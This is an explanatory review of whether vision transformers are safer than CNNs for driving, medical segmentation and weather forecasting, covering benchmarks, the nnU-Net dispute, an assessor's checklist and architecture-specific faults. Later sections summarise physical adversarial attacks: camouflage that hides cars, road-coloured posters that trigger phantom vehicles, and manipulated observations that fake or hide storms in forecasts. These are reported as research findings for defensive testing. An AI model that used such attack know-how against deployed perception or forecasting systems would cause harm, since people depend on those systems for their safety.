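|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% | 40.4% | about 7 ms |
| ViT | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 57.2% | 17 ms |
| CNN with memory, 16 frames | 54.0% | 45.3% | 39.4% | 47.0% | 17 ms |
| ViT, 16 frames | 60.5% | 46.3% | 36.9% | 49.2% | 17 ms |
| ViT with DINO features | 86.2% | 81.9% | 85.3% | 84.0% | about 40 ms |
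| ViT with CLIP features | 86.9% | 84.8% | 89.2% | 86.4% | about 67 ms |
| ViT with BLIP-2 features | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% | 88.5% | 2,355 ms |

With one input frame, the ViT outperformed the CNN in this experiment, but its lead shrank from 22 points with one change to 10 points with three. With 16 frames, the lead averaged only 2 points, and the CNN was slightly ahead with three changes, because the longer input hurt the ViT and helped the CNN. This suggests that attention alone doesn't make driving networks robust, since the ViT's lead should then have survived the longer input.

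Pretrained features raised the ViT's mean success rate by 27 to 31 points, much more than the 17-point gap between the ViT and the CNN, but they took longer to compute. The BLIP-2 version takes 2.4 seconds to make one decision. In that time, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 33 metres, further than the distance to the pedestrian in the earlier braking example. The success rates probably don't reflect this delay, because Mallak and Maalouf measured episodes in simulator steps and reported computing time separately. DINO is a much more plausible choice for a car, although its 40 milliseconds is still longer than the interval between frames at 30 frames a second.

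Moving from a rural to an urban scene and moving from day to night each reduced success by about 31% on average. Replacing cars with animals reduced it by about 10%, and light rain by 7%. Some changes of season caused much larger drops, such as 85% from autumn to spring. The effects of combined changes were not additive. Moving to an urban scene at night reduced success by 29%, slightly less than either change alone, perhaps because street lighting made the edges of the road visible. Moving from spring to summer and from day to night together reduced it by 81%.

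A developer who looked only at the best network's 88.5% average could also miss a problem with ordinary town driving. With BLIP-2 features, the ViT succeeded in 99% of episodes on a snowy rural road but in only 61% in a town on a dry summer day. Adding night-time rural recordings to its training raised the town figure to 70%.

More training data also helped. Increasing the number of summer recordings from 5 to 14 improved the ViT from 52.4% to 57.2%, a gain of 4.8 points. Mallak and Maalouf report a headline gain of 11.8 points, but they compare 5 spring recordings with 14 summer ones. The other 7 points reflect the choice of season, a confound of the same kind as those in comparisons of architectures.

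The comparison between the CNN and the ViT also has weaknesses. Mallak and Maalouf gave all the networks in a study the same learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step, instead of finding the best one for each. The ViT took 2.4 times as long per decision, so the networks had unequal computing budgets even though the researchers describe them as the same size. The CNN also used global pooling, which combines each feature over the whole image and discards much of the information about where it was. Steering depends on where the edge of the road is, so a CNN that kept this information might have done better. No CNN received pretrained features, so the experiment can't show how much of the 84% to 88.5% depends on having a transformer.

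The simulator limits the conclusions further. An episode of 200 steps lasts less than seven seconds at 30 frames a second and covers about 93 metres at 50 km/h. A network that fails in more than one in ten such episodes is far from ready for a road. Recorded drives also contain only what the recording car encountered, and these small networks have little in common with a commercial system that combines several cameras, maps or lidar. RoboBEV tests multi-camera perception networks on degraded inputs, so its setup is closer to the equipment in a real car. The results of Mallak and Maalouf are more useful for deciding which changes in conditions to test than for choosing an architecture to buy.

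### Medicine: the dispute over nnU-Net

In medical segmentation, the usual measure is the Dice score, which is twice the overlap of two outlines divided by the sum of their sizes. A score of 100% means perfect agreement, but a high average can hide a small lesion that the network missed completely. From 2021, many researchers reported higher Dice scores for transformers than for the convolutional U-Net.

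Isensee, Wald and colleagues argued in *nnU-Net Revisited* (2024) that these gains came from poor comparisons. Some researchers gave extra training data or pretraining to their transformer but not to the CNN. Others averaged the outputs of 20 networks, or used as a baseline a U-Net that they configured by hand, perhaps badly. The median study that claimed a better method used only three datasets.

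They therefore retrained the competing networks themselves, nearly all from scratch, on the same type of graphics processor with 40 GB of memory. They used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. The six datasets covered abdominal organs (BTCV and AMOS), the heart (ACDC), and tumours of the liver (LiTS), brain (BraTS) and kidney (KiTS). The table shows the Dice scores, with the number of scans in brackets.

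| Network | Type | BTCV (30) | ACDC (200) | LiTS (131) | BraTS (1,251) | KiTS (489) | AMOS (360) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net, original | CNN | 83.1 | 91.5 | 80.1 | 91.2 | 86.0 | 88.6 |
| nnU-Net ResEnc L | CNN | 83.4 | 91.7 | 81.6 | 91.1 | 88.2 | 89.4 |
| MedNeXt L | CNN | 84.7 | 92.7 | 82.1 | 91.4 | 88.3 | 89.6 |
| Swin UNETR | Hybrid | 78.9 | 91.3 | 76.5 | 90.7 | 81.3 | 83.8 |
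| Swin UNETR V2 | Hybrid | 80.9 | 92.0 | 77.9 | 90.7 | 84.1 | 86.2 |
| nnFormer | Hybrid | 80.9 | 92.4 | 77.4 | 90.2 | 75.9 | 81.6 |
| CoTr | Hybrid | 82.0 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 90.7 | 84.6 | 88.0 |

The original nnU-Net, from 2018, beat every transformer hybrid on five of the six datasets. On the sixth, ACDC, nnFormer and the second version of Swin UNETR scored slightly higher than nnU-Net, but MedNeXt, a CNN that borrows design ideas from transformers, scored higher than both.

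Some of these datasets are poorly suited to comparing the two kinds of network. Isensee and colleagues compared how much scores varied between methods with how much a single method's scores varied across the five parts of the data. On BTCV, which has only 30 scans, the random variation was larger than the differences between methods. On BraTS, nearly every method scored about the same. They recommend KiTS, AMOS and ACDC instead. The differences between methods were clearest on KiTS, where the original nnU-Net scored almost 5 points higher than Swin UNETR.

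The software around a network can matter more than its architecture. Isensee and colleagues also trained Swin UNETR in Auto3DSeg, a rival framework that configures networks automatically. Swin UNETR's score on KiTS fell from 81.3 to 52.8, even though this version started from pretrained weights. That drop of more than 28 points exceeds any difference between the CNNs and hybrids in the table.

Isensee's group develops nnU-Net and has an interest in the result, so evidence from other groups is useful. In *Benchmarking CNN-based Models against Transformer-based Models for Abdominal Multi-Organ Segmentation* (2026), the CNN SegResNet outperformed UNETR, Swin UNETR and UNETR++ on the RATIC dataset of abdominal scans. This result supports the claim that a good CNN is hard to beat, and it doesn't depend on nnU-Net.

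#### Do the hybrids need their attention layers?

A hybrid's score doesn't reveal which of its parts did the work. Wald, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Primus*, examined nine well-known hybrids and transformers to find out. They first measured how much of each network lay outside its transformer layers:

$$\text{UNet index}=\frac{\text{all weights}-\text{weights in transformer layers}}{\text{weights in a standard nnU-Net}}$$

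The standard nnU-Net has about 30 million weights. Swin UNETR has 62 million, but only 8% of them are in its transformer layers. Its other components have 1.91 times as many weights as the whole nnU-Net.

They then replaced the transformer layers with a step that passes its input through unchanged, and trained the networks again. Four of the nine networks, including CoTr and TransUNet, scored higher after the change, and two others lost less than 3%. UNETR, nnFormer and SwinUNet clearly depended on their transformer layers, but they were among the weakest networks in the study. The experiment shows that many hybrids don't need attention to reach their scores. It doesn't prove that the complete networks don't use it, because a retrained CNN can learn to do what the attention layers did.

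Wald and colleagues repeated the test with between 1% and 100% of 1,000 training scans. In four networks, the transformer layers helped more as the amount of data grew, but there was no clear trend in the other five. Only CoTr overtook nnU-Net, and only with large amounts of data.

Wald and colleagues also built a competitive transformer, Primus, which does almost all its computation in its transformer layers. They began with a plain ViT, which averaged 77.0 on four datasets. Reducing the patches from 16 to 8 voxels a side raised this to 79.4. Adding rotary position embeddings, which build the relative positions of patches into the attention calculation, raised it to 87.3. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the network better information about where its patches were. Earlier transformers may have done badly because of how they represented position rather than because they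 used attention.

Primus was still weak on small structures. On a dataset of brain metastases, it scored 57.6, compared with 66.5 for the original nnU-Net. If voxels are one millimetre across, each patch covers about half a cubic centimetre, while the typical lesion in such scans is less than a tenth of that size. PrimusV2 replaces the single patch-cutting step with a short series of convolutions, which raised the score to 66.4.

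Across nine datasets, PrimusV2 averaged 81.4, about the same as the best CNNs, MedNeXt (81.7) and the larger ResEnc L version of nnU-Net (81.5). The original nnU-Net averaged 80.7. PrimusV2 does benefit from attention, since it lost about 5 points in the development tests without its transformer layers, but it also needed convolutions to find small tumours.

Pretraining could still give transformers an advantage. *MedDINOv3* (2025) describes a ViT pretrained on medical images that beat nnU-Net by 2.6 points on AMOS and 5.5 on BTCV, and about equalled it on kidney and liver tumours. Since nnU-Net is normally trained from scratch, the gain may come from pretraining. The larger gain was also on BTCV, which Isensee and colleagues found too noisy to separate methods. They limited their conclusion to networks trained from scratch on small datasets, and expected that transformers might improve with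 more data and better transfer learning.

The medical evidence up to 2026 gives a hospital no reason to prefer a product because it contains a transformer, or to reject such a product if the supplier has compared it with a well-configured CNN and tested it on lesions as small as those the hospital treats.

### Weather: the training recipe

Weather models are harder to compare fairly, because few organisations can afford to train several large ones under identical conditions. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, instead ran ten already trained models from the same ERA5 starting data on 30 dates. The models included Aurora, Pangu-Weather, FengWu, GraphCast and both versions of AIFS.

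Garg and colleagues divide forecast error into four parts:

$$\text{error}=\varepsilon_{\text{arch}}+\varepsilon_{\text{loss}}+\varepsilon_{\text{data}}+\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$$

These come from the architecture, the loss function (or training objective), the data and the training procedure. They argue that the architecture now contributes much less than the other three combined. Their mathematical reason is that graph networks, transformers and networks that use waves on a sphere can all approximate the atmosphere about equally well at the same resolution.

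The best evidence concerns the loss function. By the fifth day, all seven models trained on mean-squared error had lost fine detail, whatever their architecture, while the three trained on other objectives kept it. Garg and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment in which researchers changed GraphCast's loss function but kept its architecture and data the same. The change reduced the size of the smallest features the model could represent properly from 1,250 km to 160 km. The result also supports the earlier explanation for why AIFS and AIGFS both blurred heavy rain.

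Another controlled study in the same review removed Pangu-Weather's special features. Neither its three-dimensional transformer nor its separate corrections for latitude and height was crucial. A simpler two-dimensional design with better training had lower errors.

#### The attenuation coefficient

Garg and colleagues also measured how far the models underestimate extremes. If the true temperature goes beyond the range of the training data by an amount $\delta$, they predict that the average forecast will fall short by

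$$\text{bias}\approx-\alpha\,\delta$$

where $\alpha$ is the attenuation coefficient. A model with $\alpha=0$ keeps up with the extreme. With $\alpha=1$, its forecast stops rising altogether once the temperature passes the edge of its training data. The reason is that a model trained on squared error predicts an average of the outcomes it considers possible, and this average lies closer to normal weather than a record does.

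They estimated $\alpha$ from places where the temperature was at least two standard deviations from normal for the time of year. They plotted the forecast error against the size of the departure from normal and took the slope of the line as $\alpha$. If a standard deviation is 4°C and $\alpha$ is 0.28, each further 4°C above normal adds about 1.1°C to the underestimate.

In forecasts made five days before heatwaves, the coefficients ranged from about 0.001 for AIFS to about 0.28 for Aurora, both for the Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021. For cold extremes, they ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. AIFS had a coefficient of about 0.44 for both the Texas freeze of February 2021 and the winter storm of December 2022, so its success with heat didn't extend to cold. A coefficient of 0.44 means that the forecast is another 1.8°C too warm for each further 4°C of cold.

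Garg and colleagues found that these coefficients followed training strategy more closely than architecture. Graph networks and vision transformers each had a wide range of values. However, the paper describes individual models inconsistently, first giving Aurora the steepest slope at day five, then calling it moderate and placing FengWu above it. The contrast between heat and cold is more reliable than the ranking of models, although it comes from only four events.

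#### How far the evidence goes

The claim that training recipes matter more than architectures remains partly unproven. Each of the ten models has its own combination of data, loss function and training, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of architecture from that of training for any single model. They base the claim on the overall pattern across the models.

Garg and colleagues stress that the models' errors cluster tightly, but at day five the errors in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface ranged from about 24 to 39 metres, so the worst was more than 60% above the best. They also place the three top-ranked models, AIFS, FengWu and FuXi, in different families, with AIFS classed as a graph network. But the central part of AIFS is a transformer with windowed attention, and FengWu and FuXi are transformers too. Since all three use attention, the ranking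 can't show that it is irrelevant. Their lead may not be due to attention, though, because AIFS and FengWu had also trained on operational analyses.

At scales below about 800 km, weather models from the same architectural family made more similar errors than models from different families. This matters for safety because dangerous storms are often smaller than that. But models in the same family can still behave differently. Aurora and FengWu are both vision transformers that advance in six-hour steps, yet FengWu's winds gained or lost a lot of energy over 15 days and Aurora's did not. Knowing only that both were transformers would not have been enough to predict this difference.

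### A checklist for claims that one architecture is safer

A poor baseline can exaggerate a transformer's advantage. In *From Convolution to Transformer*, a recent medical comparison, Swin UNETR achieved an average Dice score of 89.7 on BraTS 2023, while a three-dimensional U-Net scored only 68.9. In tests by Isensee and colleagues on BraTS 2021, nnU-Net scored slightly higher than Swin UNETR. The editions differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a lead of nearly 21 points suggests that the U-Net was a poor baseline. *From Convolution to Transformer* didn't include nnU-Net, used a single split of the data and stopped training after three rounds without improvement, which could have been too early for a network that learned unevenly. On photographs of the retina, Swin UNETR beat a residual U-Net by just 0.09 points.

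An assessor can put the following questions to any such claim:

1. What is the strongest alternative in the comparison? For segmentation, look for nnU-Net or MedNeXt. For images in general, look for a recent CNN such as ConvNeXt, since an old ResNet may lose for reasons unrelated to attention.
2. Did both networks have the same pretraining? If only one did, the result may be about the pretraining data.
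3. Did they have similar computing budgets? Check the operations or time per input as well as the number of weights.
4. Who tuned each network, and for how long? Ask for the augmentation, learning rate and stopping rule of both.
5. What happens without the attention layers? If a retrained hybrid scores the same, its developers can't credit attention.
6. Is the difference larger than the random variation? Look for repeated training runs or cross-validation on several datasets, including some that the developers didn't use during design.
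7. Do the scores come from the same experiment? The MedDINOv3 study reports a score of about 71 on KiTS and calls it equal to nnU-Net, while nnU-Net scored 86 in the tests by Isensee and colleagues. Differences in how researchers divide and score the scans can outweigh any difference between networks.
8. Does the measure reflect the harm? Ask for results on small lesions, urban streets at night or severe cold, alongside the average.
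9. Is the network in the comparison the one in the product, with the same weights, input data and computing time?

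## Test for faults caused by patches, attention and manipulated inputs

Even a fair comparison averages results over many images, which can hide faults caused by a network's design. Some of these faults come from tokens and attention, while others affect every kind of neural network. A buyer needs to know which is which, because replacing a transformer with a CNN removes only the first kind.

| Fault | Do CNNs share it? | What to test |
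|---|---|---|
| Background tokens reused as storage | Not in this form | Whether errors cluster where tokens are abnormally large |
| Position information that doesn't fit a new image size | Partly: most have no position embeddings, but a change in the size of objects affects them too | The same scenes at every resolution the product will meet |
| Flipped bits and coarse rounding | Yes | The version that runs on the chip, with and without injected errors |
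| Manipulated inputs | Yes, although attention can spread the effect faster | Attacks with full and with limited knowledge of the network |
| Misleading explanations | Yes, although attention maps are specific to transformers | Whether hiding the highlighted area changes the output |

### Outlier tokens

In 2023, Darcet and colleagues reported that large ViTs reuse the tokens of some background patches to store information about the whole image, replacing the patches' local detail. These tokens have an unusually high norm, which is the length of a token when its numbers are treated as a vector. They mostly appear in plain areas such as sky or a blank wall, where a patch looks like its neighbours and the network loses little by overwriting it.

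Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, measured what these outlier tokens contain. They took tokens from the largest version of DINOv2, a ViT pretrained on 142 million images, and trained simple classifiers on them. The classifiers identified a patch's position 45.5% of the time from ordinary tokens, but only 7.6% of the time from outliers. Reconstructing the patch's pixels produced nearly three times as much error from outliers as from ordinary tokens. But classifiers identified the subject of the whole photograph more accurately from outliers (68.3%) than from ordinary tokens (50.0%).

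An outlier token does little harm to a classifier, because it needs only one answer for the whole image. Segmentation, detection and depth estimation are dense tasks, which need the right information at every location. If a small lesion or a distant pedestrian lies in an otherwise plain patch, overwriting that patch could remove the only evidence of it. The experiments used everyday photographs, so they don't show how often this happens in scans or road scenes.

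To fix this, Darcet and colleagues added register tokens, which are extra learned tokens that correspond to no patch. The network stores its global information in them instead of in background patches, but it has to be retrained from scratch.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a way to avoid retraining. In one ViT, they traced the outliers to fewer than ten neurons in the small two-layer network of the sixth layer. They added a blank token to the input and moved the high activity of these "register neurons" onto it. Switching the neurons off instead lowered the network's accuracy by about 20%, so the network needs that information stored somewhere. The table shows their results for DINOv2.

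| Version | Objects located without labels | Segmentation score | Depth error | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No registers | 32.2% | 48.2 | 0.387 | 86.3% |
| Trained registers | 56.2% | 49.1 | 0.382 | 86.7% |
| Registers added afterwards | 53.8% | 49.1 | 0.378 | 86.3% |

The large gain is in the first column, where the method finds objects directly from the tokens. When the researchers trained an output layer for segmentation, which a product would also have, registers improved the score by only about one point. Outliers probably have little effect on such a product's average score, but an average could still hide a missed lesion.

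The fault also varies between networks. Darcet and colleagues linked it to models with more than 300 million weights, but Baxevanakis and colleagues found outliers in several smaller models and none in the second-smallest DINOv2. In Swin, a windowed transformer, high-norm tokens clustered on meaningful parts of the image and reconstructed pixels slightly better than ordinary tokens did. Registers designed for plain ViTs may therefore not suit the windowed transformers common in weather forecasting and segmentation. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports much more severe outliers in SigLIP2, an image encoder used in many vision-language models, and the researchers had to apply the added-register method more than once.

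An assessor can check for the problem by mapping token norms across test images. If the product's errors are more common at high-norm locations, the developer should add registers and repeat the test.

### Changes of resolution or patch grid

A plain ViT trained on images of 224 by 224 pixels has one learned position embedding for each of its 196 patches. An image of 384 by 384 pixels has 576 patches, so 380 would have no embedding. Dosovitskiy and colleagues interpolated between the learned embeddings, based on their positions in the original grid, and then fine-tuned the network at the new size.

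A mismatch in the number of patches usually stops the program, so engineers notice it. A change in the shape of the patch grid is more dangerous when the number of patches stays the same. Suppose a network learned its positions from a camera of 1,600 by 800 pixels, which gives 100 × 50 = 5,000 patches. A wider camera of 2,000 by 640 pixels gives 125 × 40, which is also 5,000. If the software numbers the patches row by row and reuses the old embeddings, the patch at the left edge of the third row gets the embedding for a patch halfway along the old third row. The program runs without an error message, but the network has the wrong position for nearly every patch.

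Wald and colleagues got a large gain from better position embeddings, which shows how much position can matter. But the gain came from a change in design, so it doesn't predict how much performance would drop with a mismatched grid. That drop depends on the network, so the developer has to measure it on the product itself.

Some weather models have a similar weakness because they tie what they learn to latitude or absolute location. Some datasets start their maps at the Greenwich meridian and others at 180 degrees. If an operator supplies the wrong layout, the model receives Europe's weather in the positions it was trained to treat as the Pacific.

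Changes in physical scale cause trouble for CNNs as well. If a hospital increases the spacing between slices from one millimetre to three, a patch 16 voxels deep covers 48 millimetres of the patient instead of 16. A convolutional filter also covers three times the depth. The usual remedy for both is to resample the scan to the spacing used in training, although this can't restore detail the scanner didn't record.

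A simple test for faults at patch boundaries is to shift an image by half a patch and run the model on it again. The boxes or outlines should move by the same distance and otherwise stay the same. If the model stops detecting a pedestrian when a boundary moves from the shoulder to the waist, it has a serious fault that its average accuracy does not show.

### Bit flips and low-precision arithmetic

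A soft error is a temporary fault in which a particle, such as a neutron from a cosmic ray, flips a bit in a chip's memory. The stored number is then wrong, although the chip isn't damaged. Neural networks in cars often use 8-bit whole numbers from −128 to 127 to save memory and time. If a stored number is 5, flipping its lowest bit changes it to 4, which hardly matters, but flipping its highest bit changes it to −123.

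*Fine-Grained Fault Sensitivity Analysis of Vision Transformers Under Soft Errors* (2025) describes a test of seven ViTs on ImageNet photographs. The researchers converted the weights to 8-bit numbers, flipped randomly chosen bits, and measured how many more images each network got wrong. They varied the share of flipped bits from one in 100 million to one in 100 and repeated each experiment ten times with different random bits. ViT-Base has about 86 million weights, or 688 million bits, so the lowest rate flips about seven bits and the highest flips nearly seven million.

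Models differed by several orders of magnitude in the share of flipped bits they could tolerate. Larger networks with smaller patches generally tolerated more, which agrees with more than 70 hours of neutron-beam tests by another team. Errors did the most harm in the first transformer layer. In the middle and later layers, each layer's small two-layer network was more sensitive to errors than its attention weights. Within the first layer's attention, the base-sized models were most sensitive to errors in the matrix that produces the values, perhaps because the values carry the content that attention passes on.

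These results matter for a car because weights can stay in memory for a whole journey. A flipped bit in a weight affects every frame until the computer reloads the network, whereas one in a camera image affects only that frame. Tesla's paired chips can help, since the same random flip is unlikely to occur in both.

*Fine-Grained Fault Sensitivity Analysis of Vision Transformers Under Soft Errors* recommends protecting the most sensitive parts of a ViT with error-correcting memory, triplicated computation with a majority vote, or higher-precision numbers. Protecting only the first layer would add much less overhead than protecting the whole network. The experiments tested errors in stored weights but not in intermediate results. They also included no CNN, so they can't show that ViTs are more fragile than CNNs, which store weights in the same kind of memory and need the same protection.

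Low-precision arithmetic can also do harm when nothing has flipped. To convert ordinary numbers to 8 bits, the software divides the range between the smallest and largest value into 255 equal steps:

$$\text{step}=\frac{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}{255}$$

If a layer's values lie between −5 and 5, each step is about 0.04. A single outlier of 200 increases the step to 0.8, which leaves only about a dozen levels for the ordinary values. High-norm tokens could cause this if a developer rounds tokens as well as weights. The developer should therefore repeat the safety tests on the rounded version that runs in the car, rather than rely only on accuracy measured on a full-precision research model.

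### Manipulated inputs

Attackers can also cause errors. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) classifies attackers by their access to the network. A white-box attacker has the network's design and weights, while a black-box attacker, without either, has to rely on the network's outputs or on an attack prepared with a different network.

Attention lets a manipulated patch affect the rest of the image unusually directly. In the earlier example with three tokens, the pedestrian's torso put 66.5% of its attention on the legs and 9% on the sky. If an attacker alters the sky patch so that its score with the torso's query rises from 0 to 12, the score after dividing by 2 is 6. Since $e^6$ is about 403, the sky's weight rises to 97.6%. The torso's output changes from (2.9, 7.1) to (4.9, 5.1) and now contains almost no information about the person.

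In a plain ViT, one patch can affect every token in the first layer. In a windowed transformer, it can at first affect only its own window, and in a CNN only its near surroundings. But later layers spread the effect in those networks too, and the tests on driving detectors show that attacks can succeed against networks without attention.

#### Driving detectors

Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, tested whether a patterned covering could hide a car from networks that combine images from several cameras. They designed the pattern with white-box access to one version of BEVFormer. In simulation, it reduced that version's average precision for the car, a detection score with a maximum of 1, from 0.618 to 0.191. The pattern also worked on networks that the researchers had not used to design it,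 such as a smaller BEVFormer, whose score fell from 0.721 to 0.285.

They then applied the pattern to a full-size Audi and photographed it from a platform with six cameras. The success rate is the share of views in which a network detected the car in normal paint but missed it in camouflage. It was 49.6% for the BEVFormer they had access to, and 47.0%, 64.4% and 42.1% for the three black-box networks. The highest and lowest rates came from two versions of BEVDet, a detector with a convolutional backbone. These versions differ in how the developers sampled the training data, so training made more difference than the choice between BEVDet and BEVFormer.

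A detector can also make the opposite error and report a vehicle that isn't there, which could make the car brake hard in front of following traffic. In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) caused this error with posters that resemble the road surface, placed 7 to 10 metres from the car. They had white-box access and tested each of three detectors with two backbones, a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a small Swin transformer. They counted an attack as successful if the detector reported a vehicle within a set distance of the poster's centre.

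| Detector | ResNet-50, within 2 m | Swin, within 2 m | ResNet-50, within 0.5 m | Swin, within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 62.6% | 60.2% | 23.3% | 28.8% |
| BEVDet4D | 49.1% | 39.1% | 17.7% | 15.7% |
| BEVFormer | 44.5% | 37.3% | 8.2% | 8.9% |

The Swin versions were harder to fool by 2 to 10 points with the looser limit, but easier to fool in two of the three detectors with the stricter one. Without a poster, the rate was at most 1.5%. An unoptimised picture of a vehicle on the road fooled the convolutional BEVDet4D in 45.1% of attempts, so part of the problem is that these detectors can mistake a flat picture for a solid object.

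In physical trials with a front camera, the posters succeeded in 49.4% of frames in sunlight, 28.3% in shade and 19.5% indoors. The researchers trained the detector themselves for that camera. Neither they nor Lyu and colleagues attacked a complete commercial system, in which lidar, radar or tracking over time might reject the error. The rates apply only to the perception network and don't measure the chance of a crash.

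Convolutional detectors have the same weakness. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, designed a patch using two such detectors and tested it on those two and a third. On everyday photographs, the average detection score was 28 with the designed patch over the objects, compared with 54 with a plain grey one. On the third detector, to which the attack had no access, the score fell from 57 to 32.

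#### Weather models and medical segmenters

Attackers can often get white-box access to weather models because many developers publish the model weights, but they would also need to alter the observations. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) assumes an attacker with less influence on the data than one average weather satellite, out of about a hundred that supply it. The paper tests attacks on GenCast, a Google model that makes forecasts by gradually removing noise, so the results concern AI weather models in general rather than vision transformers specifically.

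The researchers chose 100 cities and altered the model's starting data two days before the target time. At the largest permitted change, the attack raised the forecast wind by an average of 30.7 metres per second, the temperature by 24.6°C and 12-hour rainfall by 221 millimetres. Much smaller changes could produce a false extreme. The attack could also hide real danger, removing the rain of Cyclone Amphan from a forecast for the Bay of Bengal and moving Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall away from New Orleans. The detection methods the researchers tried found less than 3.1% of the manipulations, even under ideal conditions.

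These figures probably overstate how easy a real attack would be. Imgrund and colleagues changed the finished grid of starting data, but a real attacker would have to change satellite measurements, which a forecasting centre checks and blends with other observations before they reach the model. However, the researchers set a cautious limit on the attacker's influence. A forecasting centre could run the same data through a physics-based model as a check, since an attack designed for one model may not have the same effect on another.

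Weather models without attention can be vulnerable too. In *FABLE*, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) show a white-box attack that makes a graph-based network forecast false heavy rain over Iowa. Their own method aims to change the forecast in chosen places while keeping the altered data realistic.

The rates from driving and weather forecasting don't carry over to medical segmentation. An attacker would have to change the scan on the scanner or in the hospital's network, and the harm would be a misplaced outline rather than a missed car. A manufacturer should therefore test its own segmenter, assuming the attacker has white-box access, and report how far an attack can move the outline of each tumour and organ before a clinician would notice a change in the scan. Checking that scan files are unaltered would protect transformers and CNNs equally.

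#### Defences and their cost

Adversarial training adds manipulated examples to the training data. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned BEVFormer on 500 images of camouflaged cars, which raised the model's score from 0.191 to 0.615, almost the original value. The smaller version recovered only to 0.479. The test used the same camouflage as the fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether the training protects against a new pattern. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning reduced the success rate of an older, conspicuous poster to under 2%, but their varied, road-coloured posters still succeeded about 20% of the time.

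Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, studied how fine-tuning changes a ViT internally. Despite the title, they used ordinary blur and random noise, not deliberate attacks. Fine-tuning on 10,000 strongly blurred photographs raised accuracy on new blurred ones from 64.9% to 75.3% and hardly changed accuracy on clear photographs. However, training on blur didn't help with noise, and training on noise didn't help with blur. After fine-tuning, the correct answer appeared in earlier layers, but the features the network used to represent images stayed much the same. The network had apparently learned to handle one kind of damage, so this gives little reason to expect protection against an attacker who can choose another.

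A certified defence guarantees robustness to a defined threat, usually one patch up to a given size anywhere in the image. *MRCert* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of test images that the system classifies correctly and can prove robust. PatchCleanser, a widely used method, runs the classifier repeatedly, each time with a mask over a different part of the image. The masks are large enough that at least one completely hides any permitted patch. If the predictions disagree, a second round of masks decides the result. PatchCleanser certifies an image if the classifier is right under every pair of masks.

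According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), PatchCleanser classifies 83.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly and certifies 62.1% against a patch covering 2% of the image. *CertMask* (2025) reports higher robust accuracy against a patch of the same size, with 75.5% for a ViT and 68.5% for a ResNet. The ViT was also more accurate without an attack (84.5% compared with 81.7%), so the result doesn't show that attention itself helps.

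Tests on traffic signs are closer to real driving. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), PatchCleanser at first certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of sign images for two CNNs, because the networks had not been trained on masked signs. Training them on masked images raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, which still left at least 40% of the images without a guarantee. The training also lowered accuracy on unaltered signs by 0.6 and 2.4 points.

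Computing time is another drawback. The traffic-sign test needed 666 runs of the network per image, one for each of 36 masks and one for each pair of masks. An ordinary image on which all the answers agree needs only the 36 single-mask runs. At 17 milliseconds each, the time Mallak and Maalouf measured for their small ViT, these would take 0.6 seconds one after another, and a car at 50 km/h would travel 8.5 metres in that time. Running them in parallel is faster but needs a larger chip.

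*STRAP-ViT* (2026) transforms suspicious tokens inside the network, which takes less computation than certified defences but provides no certificate. It reached 77% to 79% accuracy on attacked ImageNet photographs, but an attacker who designs a patch with this defence in mind might succeed more often. The certificates from other defences cover only the label of a single image, so they offer no protection against a camouflaged car, a false box on a map or an altered forecast. They are also much more limited than formal verification of a whole system.

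### Attention maps as explanations

A supplier may offer an attention map as proof that its network based its output on the tumour or the pedestrian. A map is plausible if it highlights what a person would expect, and faithful if it highlights what the network used. A map can be plausible but unfaithful, which is dangerous because it gives a clinician a reason to trust a wrong answer.

The simplest map shows how much attention the class token gives to each patch in the last layer. By then, each token already contains information from many others, so a bright patch may reflect something elsewhere in the image. Attention rollout is meant to correct this by multiplying the attention matrices of all the layers. Mondal and Jagtap explain that rollout leaves out other parts of the network and that its maps can look the same whichever object they are meant to explain. If a picture contains two animals,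 the map may highlight both when the output concerns only one. A later method traces relevance back from a particular output and separates the two much better.

Outlier tokens create bright background spots in attention maps, unrelated to the subject. Jiang and colleagues found that registers made the maps look cleaner. But when they used DINOv2's maps to outline objects, trained registers raised the share of correct pixels from 87.6% to 91.4% and lowered the average overlap with the true outlines from 38.3% to 33.9%. A cleaner map is therefore not necessarily more accurate, and even an accurate outline of an object doesn't prove that the network used the object.

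Chung, Won and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, compared attention maps with other explanation methods on images of bowel polyps, breast tumours, inflamed gullets and broken bones. The maps' usefulness depended on the task, and they didn't consistently provide enough insight for medical decisions. *There is More to Attention* (2025) proposes filtering the maps statistically and checks the results partly against where people look. Agreement with human gaze is evidence that a map is plausible, but a supplier who cites it still has to show that the map is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its output.

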